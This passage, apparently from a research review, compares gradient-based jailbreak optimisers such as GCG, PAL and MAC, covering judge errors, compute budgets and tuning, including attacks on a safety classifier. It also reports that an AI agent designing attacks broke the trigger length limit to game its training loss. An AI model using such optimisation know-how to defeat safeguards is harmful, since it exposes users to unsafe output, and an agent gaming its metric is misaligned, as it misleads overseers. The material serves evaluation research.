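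Given the rejection rates that *AdversariaLLM* reports, a search without the retokenisation check could easily end on a trigger whose tokens change when its text is retokenised. Someone auditing a model on their own hardware can feed in the token IDs directly, so we can still learn something about the model from the trigger, but under a different threat model.

The remedy is to decode the winning trigger to text, insert it into the full conversation, retokenise the whole conversation, and measure the loss again. A comparison should report this second loss, along with the share of triggers whose tokens changed. Discarding the changed triggers would be too strict, because some may still work.

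### Low loss on one input, poor results on others

A search can also fit its training input too closely. *Claudini* includes an attack on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The study reports losses on one harmful query used for optimisation, and both losses and ASR on 40 held-out queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Method | Loss on the optimised query | Loss on held-out queries | ASR on held-out queries |
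|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Agent-designed, run 2 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |
| Agent-designed, run 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |

The three existing methods have the lowest losses on the optimised query and the worst results on the others. Across the five rows, the rankings by training loss and by ASR have a Spearman correlation of −0.8, so lower training loss tended to go with lower ASR. The ranking by held-out loss matches the ranking by ASR exactly. This suggests that loss was a reasonable proxy for ASR here, as long as it was measured on queries not used for optimisation.

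Five methods are too few to establish a general rule. *Claudini* also chose the two agent-designed methods because they had the highest ASR in their runs, which probably overstates their performance. The description does not make it entirely clear whether each trigger was reused on the held-out queries or each method searched again. Reusing the triggers would measure their universality, while searching again would measure how well the algorithm copes with new tasks.

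The same experiment shows that a training loss is easy to game. Late in one run, the AI agent designing the attacks lengthened the trigger beyond the permitted limit, searched over random seeds, and started each search from the previous best trigger. These tricks sharply reduced the reported training loss but did not help on held-out queries.

Held-out success also needs a baseline without an optimised trigger, such as the exclamation marks that Ben-Tov and Sharif put in the handcrafted template.

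### How judge errors change the ASR

A comparison needs a way to decide whether each response counts as a success. This is easy for classifiers, because the label is either the wanted one or not, and for attacks that aim at one fixed output. An ordinary jailbreak has no single correct output, so most studies use a language model or a simple rule to judge the response.

Let $q$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of real jailbreaks that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as jailbreaks. The measured rate is then

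$$\text{ASR} = sq + f(1-q)$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, true rates of 50% and 30% become measured rates of 50% and 34%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. The distortion is worse against a strong defence, where a true rate of 2% becomes a measured 11.6%, mostly from false positives.

The order can also change if the judge makes different errors on different optimisers' responses. Suppose one optimiser has a true rate of 30% and its failures are clear refusals, so $f$ is only 0.05. Another has a true rate of 25%, but its failures are rambling answers that the judge often marks as successes, so $f$ is 0.2. With $s$ still at 0.9, the measured rates are 30.5% and 37.5%, which ranks the weaker optimiser first.

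Rules based on refusal phrases are especially vulnerable to this. AutoDAN, a jailbreak method based on a genetic algorithm, stops when the response contains no such phrase. Du and colleagues tested it against the *TrapSuffix* defence and found that all of AutoDAN's reported successes on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B were false, as were 96% of those on Vicuna-13B. They had trained the models to produce harmless non-refusals, so this is close to a worst case, but anyone evaluating the defence with the same rule would have concluded that it had failed.

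The threshold for success matters too. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a jailbreak. Under their rubric, a response that contains explicitly prohibited or unsafe content scores a 4, so such a response could count as a failed attack.

Their definition of ASR has a larger effect, because it counts a jailbreak as a failure if the trigger contains one of the defence's traceable patterns. The Transfer attack produced 91 jailbreaks on the defended models, but all were traceable, so its reported ASR is zero. The average reported ASR over all five attacks is about 1% (the abstract's "below 0.01%" seems to be a proportion mislabelled as a percentage). Counting every jailbreak gives 124 in what appear to be 1,500 attempts, or about 8%. The narrower definition may suit a provider that wants to trace attackers, but it doesn't measure how often the model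 gives harmful answers.

Evaluators also choose how many responses to judge per run. *AdversariaLLM* evaluates the current trigger at every step, which shows how an attack develops and can find a working trigger that selecting by loss would have missed. It also creates many more opportunities for judging errors. If a judge wrongly accepts one harmless response in a thousand, and its errors are independent, a run with 500 harmless responses has a 39% chance of at least one false success. Errors on similar triggers are unlikely to be independent, so the actual chance is probably lower.

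Counting success at any step also favours optimisers that take many small steps. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, RAL tries 32 candidates per step and GCG tries 512, so under the same FLOP budget RAL would get at least 16 times as many chances to pass the judge. It is fairer to compare optimisers by judging one trigger per run, chosen by loss, and sampling the same number of responses for each trigger.

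### HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT

Three benchmarks from 2024 still supply much of the material for jailbreak evaluation. HarmBench provides harmful requests and a fine-tuned judge. JailbreakBench provides 100 harmful requests and a standard protocol. StrongREJECT provides 313 requests, a smaller set of 60, a rubric that a general-purpose model can use to score responses, and the fine-tuned judge that Ben-Tov and Sharif used.

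Researchers now often combine parts of different benchmarks. Ben-Tov and Sharif scored responses to ClearHarm requests with the StrongREJECT judge, while Du and colleagues scored responses to JailbreakBench requests with their own GPT-4o prompt. Readers therefore can't tell what "ASR on JailbreakBench" measures unless the paper also names the judge, its threshold and the rule for choosing responses. Du and colleagues also used JailbreakBench as the source of harmful questions for training their defence, so their results on its 100 requests are apparently not held-out.

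JudgeZoo, the companion package to *AdversariaLLM*, makes these choices easier to reproduce. It implements 13 judges, including those of HarmBench and StrongREJECT and several versions of Llama Guard, and warns users when their settings differ from the original ones. But using a judge consistently doesn't make it accurate. According to the paper, fine-tuned judges either agree poorly with people or have faulty or slow implementations, and results from prompted models vary with the prompt and the model. The paper gives no error rates for the 13 judges, so readers can't use it to decide which one to trust.

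HarmBench and JailbreakBench were also built to test complete attacks. They can show which attack breaks a model most often, but they can show which optimiser is best only if the researcher keeps the rest of the attack the same.

### How the winner depends on the measure

In the following invented example, four optimisers each run on the same four tasks. The judge scores ten responses per task. The best value in each summary column is in bold.

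| Optimiser | Best loss on each task | Mean best loss | Mean final loss | Median budget used to reach a loss of 1.5 | Mean rank by best loss | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 3.3 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 40% | **1.75** | 55% |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | **0.50** | 0.80 | 30% | 2.00 | 50% |
| C | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.65 | **0.65** | 35% | 2.50 | **60%** |
| D | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **5%** | 3.75 | 40% |

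Optimiser A finds the best trigger on three tasks and gets stuck on the fourth. That failure gives A a poor mean loss, but A still has the best mean rank because the failure counts only as last place on one task. Optimiser B finds good triggers and then moves away from them, as the original GCG can. This makes B's final loss worse, although its user could have saved the better trigger.

D suits someone who needs a moderate loss quickly, but its lead depends on the threshold, and it would never reach a threshold of 0.7. C has the highest ASR but only the second-best mean loss, which could reflect a real difference in its triggers, a judge error or chance.

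### A primary measure and its checks

The best primary measure for comparing optimisers is their mean rank across tasks, with the ranking on each task based on the lowest loss each run reaches within its budget, after retokenisation. Ben-Tov and Sharif use this mean rank, although they don't mention a retokenisation check for every optimiser in their published settings. Ranking within tasks prevents one difficult instruction, or one model with unusually high losses, from dominating the average.

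Mean rank hides the size of the differences between optimisers, since a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 2. It also depends on which other optimisers are included. When Ben-Tov and Sharif added a fifteenth optimiser to their jailbreak benchmark, MAC's mean rank went from about 3.5 to 4.03, although MAC had not changed.

A comparison should therefore report these alongside it:

- The losses themselves, with their spread, and whether they are sums or averages over target tokens.
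- The best loss so far at several points in the budget, which is more informative than the time to one threshold.
- ASR for the trigger with the lowest loss in each run, with the judge, threshold and number of responses. For embedding models, appeared@10 takes its place.
- The same success measure on held-out inputs, with and without an optimised trigger.
- The judge's error rates on a sample of responses that people have labelled, taken separately for each optimiser.

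The labelled sample also allows a rough correction. Rearranging the earlier formula gives $q = (\text{ASR} - f)/(s - f)$, which turns the measured 34% in the first example back into 30%. The correction is unreliable when $s$ and $f$ are close or the sample is small.

If the question is how vulnerable a particular model is, held-out ASR should be the primary measure instead, because a defender needs to know how often the model will produce harmful answers.

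## Giving every optimiser the same compute

More compute usually lets a search reach a lower loss, so a fair comparison has to give every optimiser the same amount. Researchers measure compute in four units, and two runs that match in one unit can differ widely in another.

| Unit | What it counts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Updates of the trigger | The number of candidates per step, and any other work within a step |
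| Model queries | Texts sent to the target model | Gradients, text length, model size, and the use of other models |
| Wall-clock time | Hours of running | Differences in hardware and in the quality of the code |
| FLOPs | Estimated arithmetic operations | Idle hardware, memory limits, and savings from efficient code |

### Steps, queries and hours

Steps are the easiest unit to match but the least informative. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, 2025) allowed their own method, DJA, and four existing ones up to 300 iterations each "to ensure a fair comparison". On Llama-3-8B, total running time over the test set still ranged from 1.7 hours for COLD-Attack, which runs gradient descent on soft tokens, to 23.2 hours for AdvPrefix. DJA took 3.7 hours and GCG took 16.1.

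A DJA iteration also involves more work than a GCG iteration. Before each round of up to ten iterations, DJA samples at least 30 responses from the target model and has a judge score them, and this work isn't counted as an iteration. In a separate test on the same model, DJA needed an average of 1.93 rounds per prompt. If that average carries over, DJA ran at most 1,930 iterations on the 100 test prompts, and they averaged at least 6.9 seconds each. GCG failed on 58 prompts and presumably ran all 300 iterations on those, so its iterations averaged at most 3.3 seconds each.

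The limit of 300 also suits DJA. Xiu and colleagues chose it because DJA usually succeeds within 30 rounds, whereas GCG's original setting is 500 steps.

Queries are a better unit when they are the attacker's main constraint, for instance because a commercial service charges for each request or limits the request rate. They work less well for white-box optimisers. A HotFlip step computes a gradient and evaluates no candidates, so a budget that counts only candidates would let HotFlip run forever. The number of queries also grows in proportion to the number of inputs the trigger has to work on, so a GCG step with 512 candidates takes 512 queries for one instruction and 10,240 for 20.

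Wall-clock time depends on the code as well as the algorithm. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their implementation of GCG with nanoGCG, 500 steps took about 60 minutes in theirs and about 149 minutes in nanoGCG. They attribute the gap to engineering differences, such as nanoGCG repeatedly clearing the GPU's memory cache. Under a one-hour limit, nanoGCG would have completed only about 200 steps, and a reader could have mistaken slow code for a weak algorithm.

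BEAST was originally designed to stop after one minute. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, judged that this limit made BEAST incomparable with other attacks, so they let it run for longer. They reported each attack's total FLOPs, which do not depend on the hardware.

### Estimating FLOPs

Both large comparisons adopted this approach. *Claudini* gives the formula, which Boreiko and colleagues based on an approximation from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 work on scaling laws:

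$$\text{FLOPs}_{\text{forward}} = 2N(i+o) \qquad \text{FLOPs}_{\text{backward}} = 4N(i+o)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding tables that convert tokens to vectors, and $i+o$ is the number of input and output tokens. The factor of 2 arises because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass because in training it computes gradients for both the weights and the values passed between layers.

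Take a model with 8 billion non-embedding parameters, and suppose the prompt, trigger and target response come to 73 tokens. One forward pass then costs

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 73 \approx 1.17 \times 10^{12} \text{ FLOPs}$$

Computing a gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, which together use as much compute as three forward passes. A GCG step with 512 candidates therefore uses as much as 515 forward passes, or about $6 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs, and 500 steps use about $3 \times 10^{17}$. Ben-Tov and Sharif set this amount as the cap in their jailbreak benchmark and describe it as roughly one original GCG run.

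The number of steps that the cap allows depends on the model size and the number of tokens. *Claudini*'s random-target benchmark has a cap of $10^{17}$ FLOPs, a third as much, but its inputs are far shorter. With a 15-token trigger, a 10-token target and 7 billion parameters, that cap allows about 550 GCG steps, ignoring any tokens that the chat template adds. The two benchmarks therefore give GCG a similar number of steps.

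### What the same budget buys

The next table applies the formula to the candidate counts in the jailbreak benchmark, for the same 8-billion-parameter model and 73 tokens. It assumes that each candidate needs one forward pass.

| Optimiser | Candidates per step | Cost per step, in forward passes | Steps for $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs | Candidates evaluated in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCG | 1,024 | 1,024 | 250 | 257,000 |
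| GCG | 512 | 515 | 500 | 255,000 |
| MAC | 256 | 259 | 990 | 254,000 |
| PAL | 128 | 131 | 1,960 | 251,000 |
| RAL | 32 | 32 | 8,000 | 257,000 |
| HotFlip | 0 | 3 | 86,000 | 0 |

All of these optimisers except HotFlip evaluate about a quarter of a million candidates, but they differ in how often they can change the trigger. GCG chooses the best of 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, while PAL chooses the best of 128 at each of nearly 2,000 steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

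The default number of candidates therefore already determines how the budget is spent. PAL ranked above GCG in this benchmark, but part or all of its lead could come from taking four times as many steps. The benchmark did not include GCG with 128 candidates, which would test this. If that version matched PAL, PAL's other changes would add little, and GCG users could get the same improvement by changing only the number of candidates.

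RAL and PAL need a similar control. RAL is PAL without the gradient, but it also uses 32 candidates where PAL uses 128. Comparing the two at their default settings doesn't isolate the gradient's effect, because RAL takes four times as many steps. Skipping the gradient saves hardly any compute, because the gradient accounts for only 3 of the 131 forward passes in a PAL step.

QCG's default of 8,192 candidates is a poor fit for this budget because it would allow only 31 steps, too few for the search to get far. Ben-Tov and Sharif cut the number to 1,024, which changes the published method but lets QCG run for more steps.

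### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate of 4N FLOPs per token for a backward pass comes from training, where the weights need gradients too. A trigger search needs gradients only for its input, so a backward pass takes roughly 2N if the code treats the weights as fixed. This hardly matters for GCG, which uses nearly all its compute to evaluate candidates. HotFlip and PEZ use nearly all of theirs to compute gradients, so they would get about 50% more steps under the lower estimate.

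$N$ is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gemma-4-26B-A4B has about 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active per token. With the 73 tokens from before, a budget of $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs allows about 1,000 GCG steps if $N$ is the number of active parameters, and about 150 if it is the total. The active number gives the better estimate of the arithmetic. All optimisers on that model are treated alike with either number, but the choice changes how far their searches get.

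A method may evaluate fewer candidates than its settings specify. In the *AdversariaLLM* tests, nanoGCG's retokenisation check rejected 54.7% of candidates. If the code drops these without drawing replacements, a setting of 512 candidates results in about 230 forward passes. A benchmark should log the number of candidates each method evaluates.

**Caching** further reduces the actual compute. All candidates in a step share the text before the trigger, so the model can process that text once and reuse the result. Suppose the 73 tokens consist of 40 before the trigger, 20 in it and 13 after. With caching, the model processes only 33 new tokens for each GCG candidate, which is 55% fewer. Beam search can reuse more, because the trigger tokens it has already chosen are also fixed. Extending a partial trigger by one token requires processing only 14 new tokens. Beam search therefore has an advantage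 if we count only the tokens processed, but not if we count full sequences, as the formula does. Either rule is defensible as long as it applies to every optimiser.

Some optimisers also shift work to **auxiliary models**. AdvDecoding samples its tokens from Gemma-2-2B, and Ben-Tov and Sharif count that model's compute towards the cap. Otherwise, a method could screen thousands of candidates with a small model, and only the few it passed to the target would count. The cap should also include the compute used to generate responses during the search and to run any judge that guides it. For a closed model, $N$ is unknown, so a benchmark can only report the number of queries and tokens separately.

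Finding a starting trigger can also take compute that goes uncounted. I-GCG, a GCG variant, starts its search on hard requests from triggers it found on easier ones, so its budget should include the earlier searches. The cap on a run also doesn't cover the compute researchers use to choose hyperparameters.

### How rankings change with the budget

Ben-Tov and Sharif also ranked their 14 optimisers at three smaller budgets, using the best trigger each run had found within each budget. The table compares each ranking with the one at $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs. The last two columns are calculated from the correlation and from the 8-billion-parameter example.

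| Budget in FLOPs | Spearman correlation with the full-budget ranking | Typical shift in places | Approximate GCG steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 0.98 | 0.8 | 166 |
| $3 \times 10^{16}$ | 0.91 | 1.7 | 50 |
| $10^{16}$ | 0.58 | 3.7 | 17 |

PAL ranked first and HotFlip last at every budget, and MAC stayed in the top three. A benchmark could therefore use a third of the compute and get nearly the same ranking. Some of this agreement comes from the experimental design, though, because the smaller budgets are earlier points in the same runs and share their seeds and starting triggers.

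At $10^{16}$ FLOPs, the ranking of optimisers is a much weaker guide to the final ranking. GCG replaces one token per step, so after 17 steps at least three of its 20 random starting tokens remain.

The beam-search methods, BEAST and AdvDecoding, are most competitive at these small budgets, though they still trail PAL, RAL and MAC. BEAST keeps 15 partial triggers and tries 15 extensions of each, which comes to about 4,500 evaluations for a 20-token trigger, or about 2% of the full budget once the passes that sample the extensions are included. By then BEAST has chosen all 20 tokens for their effect on the loss, while GCG has taken nine steps. AdvDecoding keeps 96 partial triggers, tries ten extensions of each, and finishes at about 7%. Neither method can improve its trigger after finishing, because neither goes back to change earlier tokens.

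*Claudini* appears to show a larger reversal. Its AI agent developed attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B with only $10^{15}$ FLOPs per run. At that budget, an early version built on TAO's search reached a loss of 4.22 on the training query, and a later version reached 1.19. The final evaluation allowed 300 times as much compute, and TAO then had a lower training loss than the agent's most successful method from the same run. The agent had apparently lost its advantage in training loss, though it kept its advantage on held-out queries. Anyone who develops an optimiser at a small budget should check that its lead survives at the budget where people will use it.

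### Optimisers that stop early

When an optimiser finishes without using its full compute budget, evaluators can accept the result, restart the optimiser, or run it with larger settings. Ben-Tov and Sharif accept the results from BEAST and AdvDecoding, although both use less than a tenth of the cap. Accepting the results measures the methods as published, but doesn't show what they could do with equal compute.

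Restarting BEAST until the budget runs out, as *Claudini* does, would allow about 50 runs under the jailbreak benchmark's cap. If their losses were independent and roughly normally distributed, the best of 50 would be about 2.25 standard deviations below the average. Restarts help most when results vary a lot between runs, and each additional one helps less. Even with restarts, BEAST's average loss in *Claudini*'s benchmark was 13.58, compared with 4.43 for GCG. But that benchmark uses random targets, which are hard for BEAST because it samples tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and those will rarely include the target tokens.

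The remaining option is to widen the search by raising BEAST's beam size and number of extensions from 15 to about 110 each, which would use most of the cap in one run. This is a form of tuning, and the result may be quite unlike the method originally tested. The most useful comparison would report the original BEAST and the restarted version separately, since a reader might want either a quick trigger or the best one available.

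Boreiko and colleagues let most attacks keep their original stopping rules, so the attacks did not all use the full budget. That is reasonable for measuring how much compute an attacker needs for a jailbreak. But when the score is the lowest loss within a budget, an optimiser that stops at its first success might have reached a lower loss by continuing, so the benchmark should switch off rules that stop on success.

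### Repeated candidates

An optimiser can also waste compute by evaluating the same trigger twice. Faster-GCG, which Li and colleagues first posted in October 2024, records every trigger it has tried and never evaluates one again. Li and colleagues found that about 6% of the triggers GCG evaluates are repeats.

Chance could produce most of these duplicates. With 20 positions and 256 shortlisted tokens at each, GCG has 5,120 possible swaps. If it draws 512 at random with replacement, about 25 will be duplicates, just under 5% of the batch. With 128 draws, duplicates fall to about 1%. Drawing without replacement within each batch would remove them and would not require a record of past steps.

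Li and colleagues report that Faster-GCG cuts evaluations eightfold, from 256,000 to 32,000, and running time sevenfold. Removing all repeats frees at most 6% of the budget, so it can explain little of this gain. Most of the gain would have to come from Faster-GCG's other changes, which penalise distant tokens and favour candidates with better gradients.

*Claudini*'s results cast doubt on Faster-GCG's gain. With equal FLOPs and random targets, its version of Faster-GCG had an average loss of 10.83, against 4.43 for plain GCG. The settings may have suited jailbreaks better than random targets, and Li and colleagues have since revised their paper. But a method that needs an eighth of the evaluations in one comparison can fall behind in another.

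### One long search or several short ones

Besides trading candidates per step against number of steps, a budget can be split across separate searches. *Breadth Beats Depth*, from September 2026, proposes BOSS, which wraps around GCG or one of its variants. BOSS runs ten searches of 30 steps, picks the four most promising triggers, and continues each for 50 steps, for a total of 500 steps, the same as one ordinary run.

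BOSS raised GCG's ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% to 78.7%, using suffixes optimised on that model. BOSS also gives extra weight to the instructions with the highest losses when choosing the final trigger, so the two methods differ in more than the number of searches. A second experiment varied the number of searches while keeping the total at 500 steps. Starting with several searches generally beat starting with one, but the gains did not rise steadily and often peaked at around ten. The paper measured this on the same seven target models as its main results, so the choice of ten may be partly overfitted to those models.

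BOSS also cut GCG's search time from 471 to 195 minutes, which is harder to explain. Both versions take 500 steps with 128 candidates, so the formula gives them nearly the same FLOPs. The paper attributes the saving to the staged search, but dividing 500 steps into shorter runs doesn't remove any forward passes. Running several searches in parallel might use the GPU better, but the paper gives no FLOP count to test this explanation. These results are best treated as preliminary, especially because the standard deviations in one appendix table are labelled as placeholders.

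Runs with the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute, even for the baseline, GCG. Here it runs for its usual 500 steps, but with 128 candidates per step it evaluates a quarter as many triggers as the original.

### Plotting loss against compute

A benchmark can avoid relying on a single compute budget by plotting the lowest loss found so far against FLOPs. A logarithmic compute axis keeps the early part of the search visible. Each optimiser's curve should show the average over all tasks and the spread across tasks. Ben-Tov and Sharif publish such curves for one instruction on each model, which shows how the optimisers behave but is too little data to rank them.

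If an optimiser stops early, its curve should continue as a flat line, with a mark where it stopped. If two curves cross, the better optimiser depends on the compute budget. The plot also makes claims like Faster-GCG's easier to check, because readers can see how much compute each method needs to reach a given loss.

Taking the result for a small budget from partway through a longer run can underrate optimisers whose schedules depend on the total budget. Random search changes large blocks of tokens at first and smaller ones later, and GBDA draws its final triggers only at the end. Either method might do better in a run scheduled for a tenth of the budget than when stopped a tenth of the way through a full run. For these methods, each point on the curve should come from a separate run scheduled for that budget.

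Running time and query counts should appear next to the curves, because optimisers that use the same number of FLOPs can take different amounts of time. GCG can process hundreds of candidates in parallel, while HotFlip would have to make its 86,000 steps one after another, leaving most of the GPU idle.

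## Tuning each optimiser for each model and setting

A comparison between two optimisers can be unfair even when both have the same compute, because hyperparameters determine how each one uses it. Most comparisons run every method with its *defaults*, the settings its inventors published, but these suit some models, budgets and losses better than others.

### Why default settings are unfair

An optimiser's default settings are ones that worked in its inventors' experiments. GCG's default of 512 candidates per step, for example, was used with a budget of 500 steps and may be too many for a much smaller budget.

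Ben-Tov and Sharif mostly used published settings in their jailbreak benchmark. They kept each optimiser's settings when they repeated the comparison on embedding models, although the loss was now a cosine similarity, the trigger had 30 tokens instead of 20, and the compute cap allowed about 350 GCG steps instead of 500. They acknowledge that tuning the optimisers for each model and setting remains to be done.

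Even a method's default can be unclear. Ben-Tov and Sharif run MAC with a momentum coefficient of 0.6 and attribute the value to the original paper, while *Claudini* lists MAC's default as 0.4. The two numbers add up to 1, so they may describe the same setting, with one giving the weight on old gradients and the other the weight on the new one. If not, the two benchmarks tested different versions of MAC. Publishing the update formula next to the coefficient would show which is true.

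New methods also tend to get more tuning than their baselines. Researchers try many versions of their own method during development, then run older methods once with published settings. Some of this tuning is easy to miss because it looks like part of the experimental design, such as the iteration limit that Xiu and colleagues chose to suit their own method and the ten parallel searches in *Breadth Beats Depth*. In *Claudini*, the agent had run the design that led to its best method with 46 sets of hyperparameters.

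### What happened when *Claudini* tuned the baselines

*Claudini* tested how much tuning matters on its random-target benchmark. The researchers took the 25 existing methods with the lowest average loss at their default settings and tuned each one with Optuna, using Bayesian hyperparameter search, which fits a statistical model to the scores of past trials to choose the next setting to try. Each method got 100 trials, all on Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers then ran the 12 best configurations on held-out targets for all five models, with the usual $10^{17}$ FLOPs per run.

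The next table gives the average loss over the five models before and after tuning, with each method's rank among these 12. The last two columns, calculated from the published losses, separate the model used for tuning from the other four. All the methods except ADC are variants of GCG.

| Method | Default loss (place) | Tuned loss (place) | Change on Qwen | Average change on the other four models |
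|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 3.43 (3) | 2.51 (1) | −1.80 | −0.69 |
| MAC | 3.85 (5) | 2.74 (2) | −1.82 | −0.94 |
| I-GCG-LSGM | 3.23 (1) | 2.97 (3) | −1.58 | +0.08 |
| MC-GCG | 3.88 (6) | 3.20 (4) | −1.24 | −0.55 |
| GCG | 4.43 (7) | 3.26 (5) | −2.30 | −0.88 |
| TAO | 3.26 (2) | 3.46 (6) | +0.39 | +0.15 |
| AttnGCG | 3.76 (4) | 3.68 (7) | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| SM-GCG | 5.71 (12) | 4.24 (8) | −1.25 | −1.52 |
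| MAGIC | 5.18 (9) | 4.56 (9) | +0.02 | −0.77 |
| Mask-GCG | 5.62 (11) | 5.18 (10) | −1.09 | −0.28 |
| DeGCG | 5.33 (10) | 5.37 (11) | +0.69 | −0.13 |
| ADC | 4.47 (8) | 6.03 (12) | −3.38 | +2.80 |

(The name I-GCG is confusing. In *Claudini* it refers to a method that alters the gradients GCG uses to shortlist tokens, and I-GCG-LSGM is a version that shrinks the gradients passing back through the model's normalisation layers. The I-GCG that reuses triggers from easier requests is a different method, from the paper that *Claudini* cites for MC-GCG.)

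After tuning, plain GCG, which dates from 2023, had an average loss of 3.26. This was the same as the 2026 method TAO at its default settings, and almost the same as I-GCG-LSGM, the best existing method at default settings. A paper that compared TAO with GCG at their defaults would report an improvement of 1.17, but tuning GCG gives the same improvement.

Some of the newer methods keep a lead over GCG when every method is tuned. I-GCG's lead fell from 1.00 to 0.75 after tuning, but TAO went from 1.17 ahead to 0.20 behind. The rankings of the 12 methods before and after tuning have a Spearman correlation of 0.71, which corresponds to a typical shift of 2.6 places.

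*Claudini* used default performance to choose which methods to tune, so it could have left out a good method with bad defaults. PGD had almost the same default loss as GCG, 4.44, but has no tuned score. Performance on Qwen then appears to have determined which 12 methods were run on the other models. *Claudini* also does not list which settings Optuna could change or over what ranges, so readers can't rule out that a method gained little because its ranges were too narrow.

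The individual scores are noisy too. On Qwen, GCG's losses have a standard deviation of 1.9 with default settings and 1.5 with tuned ones, and *Claudini* does not give the number of held-out targets behind each average. If the runs were independent, the change in a method's five-model average would have a standard error of about 0.3 with ten targets per model, or about 0.4 with five. The improvements in GCG (1.17) and I-GCG (0.92) are large relative to either standard error. TAO's increase of 0.20 is well within the noise, so the safer conclusion is that tuning did not help it. The gap of 0.23 between tuned I-GCG and tuned MAC is also too small to show which is better.

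### Settings that work on one model can fail on another

Excluding ADC, the average reduction in loss from tuning was 0.93 on Qwen and 0.51 on the other four models. Roughly half of the gain carried over to models that Optuna never used. Default losses were mostly higher on Qwen, so it also had more room to improve.

This average combines quite different results. MAC and GCG improved almost everywhere, while I-GCG-LSGM improved by 1.58 on Qwen but showed no average improvement on the four other models. Across all 12 methods on those four models, the tuned settings did worse than the defaults in 14 of 48 cases, with ADC the most extreme.

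| Model | GCG, default | GCG, tuned on Qwen | ADC, default | ADC, tuned on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 ± 1.9 | 5.32 ± 1.5 | 8.62 ± 2.1 | 5.24 ± 1.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 ± 1.3 | 3.05 ± 1.0 | 6.63 ± 2.9 | 10.89 ± 1.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 ± 1.9 | 3.55 ± 1.9 | 4.25 ± 2.1 | 7.02 ± 3.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 ± 1.2 | 1.68 ± 0.9 | 0.27 ± 0.3 | 1.27 ± 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 ± 1.1 | 2.72 ± 1.0 | 2.57 ± 2.2 | 5.74 ± 2.7 |

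Tuning ADC on Qwen made it as good as GCG on that model, but the same settings increased its loss on every other model. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC had the lowest loss of any method in the benchmark, including the agent-designed ones, when it used its default settings, but not when it used the settings tuned on Qwen.

A likely reason is that ADC has a learning rate, which multiplies the gradient to set the size of each step. The same learning rate therefore produces larger steps on a model with larger gradients. GCG uses the gradient only to rank tokens, so doubling every gradient would leave its shortlist unchanged. Its main settings are numbers of tokens and candidates, which mean much the same on every model. *Claudini* does not test this explanation. MAC's results don't contradict it, since rescaling every gradient by the same factor leaves MAC's ranking unchanged too.

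ADC's settings also depend on each other. It runs several searches in parallel and averages their losses, which divides each search's gradient by the number of searches. The defaults are 16 searches and a learning rate of 160, so each search has an effective learning rate of $160/16 = 10$. Cutting the number of searches to 8 with the same learning rate doubles the effective rate to 20. Tuning one setting at a time would miss this, so the two have to be tuned together.

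The results on Llama-2 are a second reason to tune for each model. Tuned GCG has the lowest loss of any method on that model, at 3.05, and tuned I-GCG is second at 3.16, a difference well within the noise. The best agent-designed method reaches 3.97, and the two agent-designed methods with the best averages across all five models reach 4.17 and 4.49. A red team working on Llama-2 would therefore do better with tuned GCG, which dates from 2023, than with any of the agent-designed methods.

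MAC's loss on Llama-2 rose slightly, from 3.42 to 3.66, which left it behind tuned GCG. But MAC with zero momentum is essentially GCG, so a search on Llama-2 that allowed zero momentum and GCG's number of candidates could have found settings about as good as GCG's. MAC's higher loss is therefore evidence that its Qwen settings suit Llama-2 poorly, not that momentum hurts there. The same reasoning applies whenever one optimiser includes another as a special case.

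### Overfitting to the tuning targets

Optuna chooses settings by their score on a fixed set of targets, so it can overfit to those targets. In *Claudini*'s tests, the training loss kept falling as Optuna ran more trials, but the loss on held-out targets stalled.

On Qwen, tuning lowered I-GCG-LSGM's loss on the training targets from 3.78 to 1.70, a drop of 2.08. On held-out targets the loss fell from 4.02 to 2.45, a drop of 1.57, so about three quarters of the improvement carried over. For I-GCG, the best trial reached a loss of 1.41 in tuning, and the held-out loss was 2.24.

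Part of this gap would appear even if every setting were equally good. Suppose 100 settings have the same true loss, and each trial's score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best score will be about 2.5 standard deviations below the true loss, so the winning setting will look about 0.5 better than it is. More trials make this bias larger, and more targets per trial make it smaller.

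Tuning can also make a method worse. TAO, MAGIC and DeGCG all had a higher held-out loss on Qwen with tuned settings than with their defaults, although MAGIC's increase was only 0.02. A benchmark can reduce this risk by including the default settings in the final round of selection and running that round on targets not used in the earlier trials.

Training losses are also a poor basis for comparing a new method with a tuned baseline. *Claudini* reports that the best method from GPT-5.5 without the copying shortcut has a training loss of 1.06 on Qwen, compared with 1.70 for the strongest tuned baseline, I-GCG-LSGM. On held-out targets, the GPT-5.5 method has a loss of 2.10 and tuned I-GCG has 2.24, a gap that could easily be chance given standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.3.

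### Why *Claudini*'s baselines rose between versions

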